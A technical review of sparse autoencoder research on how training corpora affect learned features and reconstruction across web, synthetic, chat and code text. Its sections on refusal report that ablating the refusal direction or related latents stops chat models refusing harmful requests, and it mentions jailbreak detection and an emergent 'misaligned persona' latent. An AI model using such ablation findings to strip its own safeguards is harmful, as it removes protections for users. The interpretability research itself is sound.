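In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Cho (2025) counts a latent as matched if $m_i$ is at least 0.7. He trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, most of them at layer 8. To compare corpora, he used TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, 16 of them active per token. The corpora include OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to, and TinyStories, a set of very simple synthetic children's stories.

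| Training text of the two SAEs | Latents matched |
| --- | --- |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.21% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.48% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15.45% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% |
| OpenWebText twice, different seeds | 54.85% |
| TinyStories twice, different seeds | 55.65% |

Even the best-matched pair of SAEs trained on different corpora shares only about half as many latents as two SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds. SAEs with different seeds share more latents when the dictionary is smaller, up to 83% for OpenWebText with 3,072 latents, but the comparison across corpora used the larger size, for which the baseline is 55%. The Pile and RedPajama SAEs also started from the same seed, which if anything should have increased their overlap.

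Other settings mattered less. Switching between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU left 43–60% of latents matched. Raising the number of active latents from 16 to 64 left 43% matched on OpenWebText and 33% on TinyStories. The TinyStories figure is not far above the one for the Pile and RedPajama.

Part of the mismatch probably arose because the dictionaries were still changing when Cho compared them, not because the corpora differed. He mentions that only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss had barely changed.

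### Double counting

Cho's rule lets several latents in one SAE match the same latent in the other, and he acknowledges that this makes his shares of matched latents somewhat optimistic. On OpenWebText, 3,141 latents (25.56%) in the 12,288-latent SAE had a match in an SAE with only 3,072 latents. In the other direction, 2,741 of the 3,072 latents had a match. A one-to-one pairing could therefore include at most 2,741 pairs, so it would exclude at least 400 of the 3,141 matches, or 13%.

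The surplus seems to be much smaller between SAEs of equal size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with text from FineWeb and compared different seeds under both rules. The two sets of matched latents were almost identical, with an overlap equal to 97.8% of their union. Nobody has run this check on Cho's pairs of corpora, but his 29.48% is an upper limit on the one-to-one share. Double counting could explain the gap between corpora and seeds only if it nearly doubled the seed figures and left the corpus figures unchanged.

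Cho's shares of matching latents are also not comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds, because they counted only latents whose encoder and decoder directions both matched. Cho found that encoder directions agree less than decoder directions.

### Reconstruction suffers less than the match suggests

Cho tested how well each SAE reconstructs the other corpora, using 10,000 sequences from each. SAEs trained on one web corpus still explained nearly all the variance on another, but squared error and the rise in cross-entropy were two to three times as high as on the SAE's own corpus. SAEs trained on TinyStories reconstructed the other corpora poorly.

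These results are compatible, because a small error can triple and remain small. Explained variance may also make the transfer look better than it is, because PC1 accounts for most of the variance in GPT-2's activations. If the error of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE tripled, explained variance would fall only from 99.6% to 98.8%, while content FVU would rise from 0.14 to about 0.4. Cho trained at least some of his SAEs on normalised activations, which would reduce this distortion if he also scored them on that scale. Even so, cross-entropy is the better guide, and it shows that performance does get worse when the web corpus changes.

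### Training on the model's own text

The second project, *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025), suggests a possible reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Much of the training text may be out of distribution for the language model, either because the model's pretraining contained nothing similar or because the text is too hard for it. An SAE trained on such text might learn quirks of the corpus instead of features that the model uses.

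To avoid this, they had each model write its own corpus. They gave the model only the beginning-of-text marker and let it generate text, usually about 100 million tokens in total. They then trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on each corpus, using 100 million tokens per SAE (150 million for Llama 3.1 8B).

Their main measure, the shared-feature ratio, is the share of latents in one SAE whose match in the other has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm matches the latents one-to-one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Matching one-to-one avoids the double counting in Cho's earlier study. But the two SAEs being compared were trained on the same corpus, so the ratio measures how reproducible a dictionary is, not whether two corpora lead to the same one.

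The first test used two Pythia models without instruction tuning, so collections of instructions and answers such as FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca should be unlike the models' training data.

| Training text of the SAEs | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own samples | 0.7145 | 0.2911 |
| Samples from the other Pythia model | 0.6887 | 0.2288 |
| Alpaca | 0.7138 | 0.2231 |
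| Open-Instruct | 0.7134 | 0.2210 |
| FLAN | 0.6113 | 0.1283 |

The larger model's results fit the hypothesis. On the smaller model, only FLAN is clearly worse than the other instruction sets, and Alpaca is within a thousandth of the model's own samples. The second row is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because samples from the 2.8B model gave the 1.4B model a lower ratio than Alpaca did, even though both Pythia models were trained on the Pile. If the ratio tracks unfamiliarity, those samples would have to be less familiar to the 1.4B model than instruction data. Each ratio comes from only two seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

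Against web corpora, self-generated text had no advantage:

| Language model | Own samples | FineWeb | The Pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.5258 | 0.5209 | 0.5405 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5517 | 0.5789 | 0.5778 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3881 | 0.4229 | 0.3889 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1835 | 0.2248 | 0.2222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0914 | 0.0936 | 0.1066 |

The model's own samples came last everywhere except on GPT-2, where they narrowly beat FineWeb. Cho and colleagues conclude that web corpora are diverse enough to cover what the models can represent, and that they aren't really out of distribution for models whose pretraining included web text. They also suspect that the samples lack variety, because a model's texts tend to begin with the same few tokens. Only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary appears as a first token in its samples, compared with 21% for GPT-2. The researchers propose larger samples,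 a higher sampling temperature or a more even choice of first token. Limited variety in first tokens can't fully explain the results, though, because Gemma's samples did about as well as the Pile despite starting with so few different tokens.

The ratios vary far more with the language model than with the corpus, from above 0.5 down to about 0.1. Short training is one likely reason. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion FineWeb tokens, and an average latent from one of their GPT-2 SAEs reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, compared with 52% for FineWeb in the table. The two set-ups also differ in layer, dictionary size and sparsity, so the comparison is rough.

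Cho and colleagues then spliced the SAEs into the models and tested them on five corpora: the three used for training, plus OpenWebText and TinyStories. The FineWeb SAEs raised cross-entropy markedly more than those trained on self-generated text and reconstructed less well overall, although their latents were usually more reproducible across seeds. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on self-generated text. SAEs trained on FineWeb-Edu may also transfer poorly, since it is a narrower selection from the same pages as FineWeb. The Pile's broader mix may explain why its SAEs transferred better, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

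Self-generated text did somewhat better when the team trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations. It gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. Some of these wins were tiny, such as 0.6889 against 0.6888 for Llama 3.2 3B. Its largest loss was on classifying the sentiment of film reviews with Gemma, where it scored 0.77 and FineWeb scored 0.84.

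### The fake feature ratio

Cho and colleagues also tried to count latents that reflect no real feature of the model. They fed the models random sequences of tokens and called a latent fake if it fired on more than 10% of them. The fake feature ratio is the share of fake latents in the dictionary.

Self-generated text gave the lowest ratio in five of seven models. The team attributes the two exceptions, both Pythia models, to their pretraining on the Pile, which overlaps with the web text in the comparison. All the ratios were below 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B they were 0.42% with self-generated text, 0.53% with the Pile and 0.55% with FineWeb, or about 68, 88 and 90 of 16,384 latents. On GPT-2, self-generated text and the Pile differed by less than one latent.

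The test also can't establish that a latent is "fake". In the Llama 3.1 8B SAE, 80 latents fire per token, so an average latent fires on about 0.5% of tokens. A latent that fires on more than 10% of random tokens may fire very often on any text, perhaps because it represents something general, such as position in the sequence. Comparing its frequency on random and ordinary text would show whether it does, but the ratio uses only random text.

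### Different directions can cover the same space

In Cho's first study, SAEs trained on two web corpora share less than a third of their latents, yet each reconstructs text from the other's corpus fairly well. This is mostly because latents match only if their individual directions agree, while good reconstruction only requires some combination of directions to come close to the activation vector.

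A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular directions of length 1, and another SAE has these three, written in the coordinates of the first:

$$\mathbf{b}_1=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \mathbf{b}_2=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \mathbf{b}_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

No cosine similarity between the two sets exceeds 2/3, so the SAEs share no features at a threshold of 0.7. But the first SAE's first direction is exactly $\tfrac23\mathbf{b}_1+\tfrac23\mathbf{b}_2-\tfrac13\mathbf{b}_3$. Latent activations can't be negative, so the second SAE has to omit the last term. It still recovers 8/9 of the squared length, but it needs two latents where the first SAE needs one. In a TopK SAE, the extra latent also takes one of the $k$ active slots, which another feature could have used. This would produce the pattern Cho found, in which explained variance is high but the error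 is several times larger.

There is evidence of something similar in real SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents barely affected reconstruction, even when the team compensated for their lower firing rate by removing four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable latents lay in much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into different directions. All these SAEs were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment explains disagreement between seeds better than disagreement between corpora.

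The closest evidence on SAEs trained on different texts comes from text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections from a pool of datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a one-to-one match at 0.7. The range was still 25–57% after they removed every direction with more than one possible partner, so double counting is unlikely to matter much here either. Some selections overlapped, which may have raised the highest figures. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without a sparsity constraint, gave a median match of 1%.

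Peng and colleagues also give a more formal version of the frequency argument. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$, with features ordered from most to least common. Under their assumptions, a good enough SAE with $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of the features left out if the SAE represented only the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that the theory does not specify. Two SAEs should therefore share at least the features that pass this test in both corpora. As predicted, directions were more likely to match if their latents fired often on both selections.

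If this carries over to language models, SAEs trained on different web corpora learn the same common features, which account for most of the reconstruction, and differ on rarer ones. Some of the unmatched latents would be alternative descriptions of the same activations. Others would represent things that appear often enough to be learned in only one corpus, such as the standard phrases of a particular kind of site, and the other SAE may have no good substitute for them. Cho's results don't show how much of the extra error comes from each kind of latent. A first step would be to remove the unmatched latents and measure how much reconstruction worsens on both corpora.

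The way latents fire together also seems to be specific to the training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an ideal SAE must satisfy. One is that no latent fires only when some other latent is active. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data but violated them more as the test data grew more distant from it. A latent's label from one corpus therefore needs to be checked on another, even when reconstruction there is good.

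## From web text to chat prompts

Researchers often study chat models with SAEs trained on web text or on a mixed corpus such as the Pile, although conversations differ from such text in content and form. In an early matched comparison that later work cites, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same chat model, one with text from the Pile and one with logs of real conversations.

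### Two SAEs for one chat model

The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers. Both SAEs took the residual stream at a middle layer as input. Each had 32,768 latents with ReLU activation and was trained on 400 million tokens using the same settings. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of exchanges between people and various language models.

Kissane and colleagues formatted both corpora with Qwen's chat template. Each Pile passage became a user message, so the Pile SAE's training data included the template's markers. But that data contained no assistant replies, and few of the passages would have read like requests.

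| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in cross-entropy | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| The Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| LMSYS | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |

On chat, the Pile SAE leaves 24.58% of the variance unexplained and the LMSYS SAE 18.84%, so the mismatch raises the unexplained variance by 30%. On the Pile, the LMSYS SAE leaves 25.85% unexplained and the Pile SAE 19.19%, an increase of 35%. The mismatched SAE also activates more latents, 32% more on chat and 13% more on the Pile. Extra active latents normally reduce the error, so the gap would probably be wider if both SAEs activated the same number.

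Each SAE reconstructs the kind of text it was trained on better than the other does, so neither is better overall. Chat doesn't seem harder to reconstruct than the Pile, because each SAE leaves about 19% unexplained on its own kind of text.

The damage to the model's predictions is less symmetrical. The increase in cross-entropy on chat is 29% larger with the Pile SAE than with the LMSYS SAE, while on the Pile it is more than twice as large with the LMSYS SAE as with the Pile SAE, perhaps because the Pile covers a wider range of material. The gaps in loss recovered are only 1.1 and 3.5 percentage points, because that metric divides the increase by the one from zero-ablation, which is about 10 on either text.

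The scores come from only 20 examples of 2,048 tokens each, about 41,000 in total, and from one SAE per corpus. FVU varied little between seeds in Delisle and Tan's tests, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain a gap of six percentage points. A different sample of conversations could change the exact figures.

### What the averages hide

Kissane and colleagues also tested the refusal direction, which matters for safety, because a gap of six points might seem tolerable. Andy Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

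To find this direction, researchers record the activation vector at the last token before the model's reply. They average it over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\mathbf{x}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\mathbf{x}]$$

Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. They then computed the same difference from the SAE's reconstructions. The decoder's constant vector cancels out, which leaves

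$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[f_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[f_i]\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

A latent contributes to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ only if its average activation differs between harmful and harmless instructions. The $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ from the LMSYS SAE had a clearly higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the one from the Pile SAE, and a lower squared error relative to the direction's length.

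The difference was larger when only a few latents were used. For each SAE, the researchers ranked latents by the size of their contribution, kept the top $k$ and fit their coefficients with linear regression. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the LMSYS SAE. Ranking latents one by one doesn't necessarily find the best small set, so a better search might need fewer Pile latents, but the selection method was the same for both SAEs.

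The latents also differ. The two that contribute most to the LMSYS version fire on the markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the top latent also fires on chat markers, but often after an assistant's answer, and the second fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction seems to represent harm in general, since it often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". These descriptions are based on a quick reading of each latent's top-activating examples.

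Kissane and colleagues tested whether the difference affects behaviour by taking the best-aligned latent from each SAE and removing its decoder direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the LMSYS latent's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more than removing the true refusal direction.

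Their explanation is a case of the frequency argument. The Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions to an assistant, so an SAE of this size gains more from a broad latent for harm than from a specific one for refusal.

Such a gap barely lowers explained variance, because refusal matters at very few tokens. If one conversation in 50 contains a harmful request, and the refusal direction matters at one token in 300 of that conversation, then it matters at one token in 15,000 overall, or about three in the whole evaluation sample. Even a complete failure at those three tokens would barely change the average.

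### The training text or the model checkpoint

The Pile SAE could also have failed because of the model it was trained on. To compare the effects of training data and model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has had no chat training, using the same tokens and chat formatting as before. They then tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

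The SAE trained on the base model with LMSYS text reconstructed the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also had a latent closer to the direction than any in the other SAE. For this task, the training text mattered more than the checkpoint. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without replies, also beat the Pile SAE. The advantage of chat data therefore doesn't depend on more text or on examples of models refusing.

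This ranking could differ for other model pairs, since some kinds of fine-tuning change a model far more than others. A forum post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, reports that transfer depends on the model and its fine-tuning. The SAE for base Gemma-2b performed poorly on the fine-tuned version, although some individual features seemed to carry over.

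On several larger models, SAEs trained on the base model still work well on the instruction-tuned version. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained a second set of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter model. Both sets used the same pretraining documents, but the second had Gemma's chat markers around each document. On 1,024 replies written by the tuned model, the base-model SAEs raised cross-entropy almost as little as the SAEs trained on the tuned model, though they compared less favourably on FVU.

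Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features fire, and adds some chat-specific features that hardly affect next-token prediction. Errors on these new features would increase FVU but hardly change cross-entropy. A small average effect can still be important, because the choice between refusing and complying may depend on the first few tokens of a reply, which would get little weight in a test averaged over hundreds of tokens.

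Results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar. *Llama Scope* (2024) applied SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned model, using about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, another public collection. Only the last-layer SAEs performed significantly worse. One middle-layer SAE increased cross-entropy by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the tuned model. The developers warn against reading the smaller increase as better reconstruction, because predictions on chat may be less sensitive to errors.

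*DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the comparison to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model also transferred to the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer. Fine-tuning that changes what a model writes may well change the last layers most, because they are closest to the output.

### The same tests on larger models

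The original experiment covers one small model and one activation rule. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication on larger models in *Feature Drift*. They studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, on the base models. The training data was two billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They then tested the SAEs in three steps.

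Moving from SlimPajama to LMSYS conversations with the same base model raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat model with chat text did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. The researchers don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If they are points, the first increase closely matches the Qwen experiment, where the Pile SAE's FVU was 5.4 points higher on chat than on the Pile. Changing the text again raised FVU more than changing the checkpoint, although the 5% may partly reflect a difference in how hard the two kinds of text are to reconstruct.

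The Qwen2.5 models are an exception, with almost no loss at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the pretraining data of Qwen's base models. That could explain why the base and chat models resemble each other, but the SAEs were trained only on SlimPajama. Another possible reason is that massive activations dominate total FVU, as in Delisle and Tan's tests of Qwen-2.5-7B. Measuring content FVU would show whether the remaining variance transfers equally well.

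An SAE can also reconstruct a chat model's activations well while using different latents than it uses for the base model. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on identical web text and selected the 13–17% of tokens at which the two models' activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base-model SAE's error on the chat vector was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two vectors, so the SAE captured much of what fine-tuning had changed. But only 10–50% of the latents active for either vector were active for both. The researchers call this feature drift: fine-tuning changes when existing features fire. A latent's label from the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model.

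They repeated the refusal test on Gemma 2 2B, using only the SAE trained on SlimPajama. Latents chosen for firing more on harmful than on harmless instructions in the chat model gave these results:

| Latents used | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.51 |

This dictionary is twice as wide as the one in the Qwen experiment, and its SAE was trained on five times as many tokens, yet its top-ranked latents include no single latent for refusal. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the direction at the last token of the chat template, and SlimPajama contains no such templates. They also didn't train an SAE on chat text for this test.

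Even so, the 64 latents together were enough to control refusal. When the researchers removed the combined direction, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true refusal direction. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. So a web-trained SAE can represent a chat behaviour such as refusal, but spread over dozens of latents that a person would struggle to recognise as refusal.

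*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports better transfer. On a Gemma chat model, SAEs trained on that model reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for base-model SAEs. Cross-entropy was also similar, and the researchers consider the remaining difference unimportant. These reconstructions were not limited to 64 latents, as those in the table were, so the refusal direction could still be spread over many latents.

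A much wider dictionary may reduce the problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o base model with 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. It has 64 times as many latents as the SAE in the Qwen experiment and was trained on 340 times as many tokens. When applied to chats with later versions of the model, the SAE revealed latents for a "misaligned persona" that became more active after fine-tuning on harmful data. This doesn't show that greater width would produce a refusal latent, because ordinary text contains many villains and toxic speakers but few refusals by an assistant.

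In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B IT, including requests disguised by jailbreaks the detectors had not been trained on. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the full activation vector, was almost perfect, while detectors based on SAE latents did worse. Training the Gemma Scope SAEs further on chat replies closed about half the gap, as did training new SAEs on chat alone. This confirms on a larger model that chat text helps, but some information about harmful intent was still missing from the latents or hard to extract from them.

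### Chat markers and whole conversations

Developers training SAEs for instruction-tuned models must also decide how to present the text. The usual method joins documents together and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so a token can attend to an unrelated document earlier in the block. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that this harms SAEs for instruct models more than SAEs for base models. They compared SAEs trained on Pile text in blocks, chat data in blocks and chat data processed one conversation at a time, using seven Llama and Qwen2.5 models and about 41 million tokens per SAE.

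The following results are for ReLU SAEs, except that the last row gives interpretability scores from GPT-4o for latents on the same Llama model. Errors are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error on held-out conversations, so a difference of 1 means a factor of two in mean squared error.

| Measure | The Pile, in blocks | Chats, in blocks | Chats, one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error on special tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.20 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
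| Error on all tokens, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.69 | −0.92 | −0.95 |
| Latents with a clear pattern, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |

On special tokens, which include the chat template's markers, the Pile SAE's squared error is about 13 times that of the SAE trained on chats in blocks. Over all tokens, in the Llama example, replacing the Pile with chats cuts the error by only about 15%. Ordinary Pile text has no chat template, which probably explains much of the gap on markers. Kissane and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a template.

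Processing conversations one at a time improves reconstruction further, though by less than changing the text does. It has a larger effect on interpretability, doubling the share of latents with a clear pattern. These SAEs all had a tenth of the training tokens used in the Qwen experiment, so longer training might narrow some of the gaps. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues kept almost all of the improvement when they limited conversations to 2,048 tokens, the same length as the blocks, so longer contexts don't explain it.

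Some developers have moved to chat data or a mixture of chat and web text. The company Goodfire found that LMSYS-Chat-1M worked well for training an SAE on Llama 3 8B. In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025), Goodfire describes its later SAEs as building on that work. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses SAEs trained on a blend of 64% Pile text and 35% LMSYS conversations. Their loss recovered was high on both the blend and Wikipedia articles, but that measure could easily miss a poorly represented behaviour such as refusal.

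### FineWeb-Edu SAEs on chat models

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The SAEs were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, and cover the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer. The developers chose instruction-tuned models because people deploy them in practice, and FineWeb-Edu because it is open and makes the work easier to reproduce.

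These SAEs were trained on the chat model but not on chat text, the combination that did worse in the Qwen 1.5 experiment. The Pile results suggest that their FVU on conversations would be several percentage points higher than that of equivalent SAEs trained on chat, and their L0 could also be higher. The difference could be larger than for SAEs trained on the Pile, because FineWeb-Edu is narrower. It could also vary by type of conversation, and be smaller for requests to explain a school subject, which resemble the training pages, than for casual talk or attempts to get around a refusal. A fair test would therefore report these types separately.

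## From web text to code, mathematics and reasoning traces

The FineWeb-Edu SAEs for Qwen3 would be the natural ones to test on source code and worked mathematics. Obvious test sets would be HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic word problems. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* sets aside a billion tokens to evaluate these SAEs, but draws those tokens from the same distribution as the training text. No published study seems to have trained an SAE on FineWeb-Edu or similar text and then reported its FVU, L0, loss recovered or unused latents on code or reasoning prompts, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence for now.

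The most direct evidence is a breakdown of Gemma Scope's results by type of text, because it measures how much the SAEs disturb the language model on mathematics. A study of SAEs trained on image captions is the next most relevant. It involves a different kind of model, but it tests how SAEs trained on a narrow kind of text handle exam-style questions. Research on "reasoning latents" is less relevant because it examines when latents fire, not how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Work on SAEs trained on reasoning traces is the least informative about web-trained SAEs, because there seems to be no comparison of the two on the same traces.

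### Gemma Scope on parts of the Pile

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs separately on different parts of the Pile, a dataset that combines many sources. The SAEs had about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers spliced each SAE into its model and measured the rise in cross-entropy at several levels of sparsity. The rise was smallest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of automatically generated questions with short answers, and largest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suggest that the mathematics is easy because it is so formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. They discuss only these two extremes, not how code compares.

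These SAEs are a poor substitute for SAEs trained on FineWeb-Edu. Their training text resembles the pretraining data of Gemma 1, which includes mathematics and code as well as web pages, so it already covers material like a mathematical question. Europarl is a better example of a change of text, and it gave the worst result. But Gemma 2 also learned mostly from English, so its activations on other languages may be less orderly, and the scores don't show whether the poor result comes from that or from gaps in the dictionary.

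Cross-entropy may also understate reconstruction error on DeepMind Mathematics. The generated questions follow a limited number of templates, so the next token is easy to guess and cross-entropy may rise little even if the reconstruction is rough. FVU for each subset would help to show whether this is the case.

Cross-entropy can also mislead when it is measured on a user's prompt. Splicing an SAE trained on the base model into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered the model's cross-entropy on user prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that post-training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict what users will type, so the model may predict prompts poorly even without the SAE. For a coding or mathematics problem, it is therefore better to measure the rise in cross-entropy on the model's solution than on the problem statement.

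### What makes code easy or hard to reconstruct

Code could well be easier to reconstruct than prose, because much of it is repetitive: a file reuses the same names, imports follow a fixed form, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. At many tokens, the language model may have little to represent beyond the obvious continuation, and a few general latents could cover that.

Other properties of code make it harder to reconstruct. Many tokenizers turn a run of spaces into a single token, which ordinary prose rarely contains. In Python, the activation vector at that token has to encode how deeply the line is nested, because this determines what may follow. A variable name such as `n_left` has a meaning that the programmer chose earlier in the file, and a tokenizer may split it into several pieces. Some syntax, such as Java's annotations or the selectors in a style sheet, is routine in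 one language and absent from everything else. The web pages used to train an SAE will include some of this in tutorials, but perhaps not often enough for the SAE to learn latents for it.

Language models do seem to make fine distinctions in this area. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about a million latents each on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The SAEs took the experts' combined output as input, so the researchers could calculate how much each expert contributed to each latent. One latent, which GPT-5.5 labelled "Binary search loop condition", fires only on the less-than-or-equal sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list.

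Some experts specialise in particular kinds of code. In a sample of the latents that one expert in layer 30 mainly drives, 86.7% concerned Java, compared with 1.9% in a sample from the other experts. For another expert, 78.6% concerned front-end web code such as HTML, CSS and JavaScript, compared with 3.5%. FineWeb's rule against curly brackets removes many pages in these languages, so an SAE trained on FineWeb-Edu for the same model would have little opportunity to learn distinctions that the model makes.

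The overall proportions also support this. GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 experts of layer 30 by subject and placed 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues conjecture that these shares reflect the mix of the model's pretraining data. Qwen has not disclosed that mix, but they cite Llama 3's, which Meta reports as about 17% code and 25% mathematics and reasoning. An SAE trained on text with much less code, mathematics and reasoning would divide its latents among subjects very differently from how the model divides its experts.

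An SAE without a latent for binary search would probably use broader latents, such as those for comparison signs or programming in general. The reconstruction would then keep the information that the text is code but lose much of what this particular line does. In the refusal case, the Pile SAE similarly had a latent for harm but none for declining a harmful request.

An average over all tokens could hide such a loss. Suppose an SAE raises cross-entropy by 0.30 evenly across web text. On code, it raises cross-entropy by 0.05 at brackets, keywords and indentation, and by 0.55 at names and values. If each group makes up half the tokens, the average increase on code is also 0.30, even though the increase at names and values is almost twice that on web text. A test on code should report separate scores for these groups.

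### Comparing benchmarks by their latents

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes TopK SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The SAEs cover the residual stream of every layer, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. The team trained them on samples of its own pretraining data, leaving out very large vectors. Its account of the training doesn't include separate reconstruction scores for code or mathematics.

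The team does use the SAEs to compare benchmarks. For each problem $x$, it records the set $F(x)$ of latents that fire at the last token, and it combines these sets into a footprint for the whole benchmark $\mathcal{D}$:

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcup_{x \in \mathcal{D}} F(x)$$

Benchmarks with similar footprints probably test similar abilities, and a benchmark is redundant if a small sample of its problems yields most of its footprint. To illustrate redundancy, the team cites a GSM8K problem about spools of thread and a problem about socks from MATH, a harder benchmark. Both ask what percentage of the items are a certain colour.

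Footprints could show whether code and web pages use different parts of a dictionary, but not whether the dictionary is good enough for code, because a TopK SAE activates its $k$ best candidates even when none of them fits well. Footprints also depend on sample size. With 50 latents per problem, the 164 problems of HumanEval could activate at most 8,200 latents, or about an eighth of the 65,536 in the Qwen3-8B SAEs. The team reads only the last token of each problem, so a footprint describes the model's state before it answers and omits the solution. A test on long reasoning would have to include the tokens that the model writes.

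### Reconstruction error in long traces

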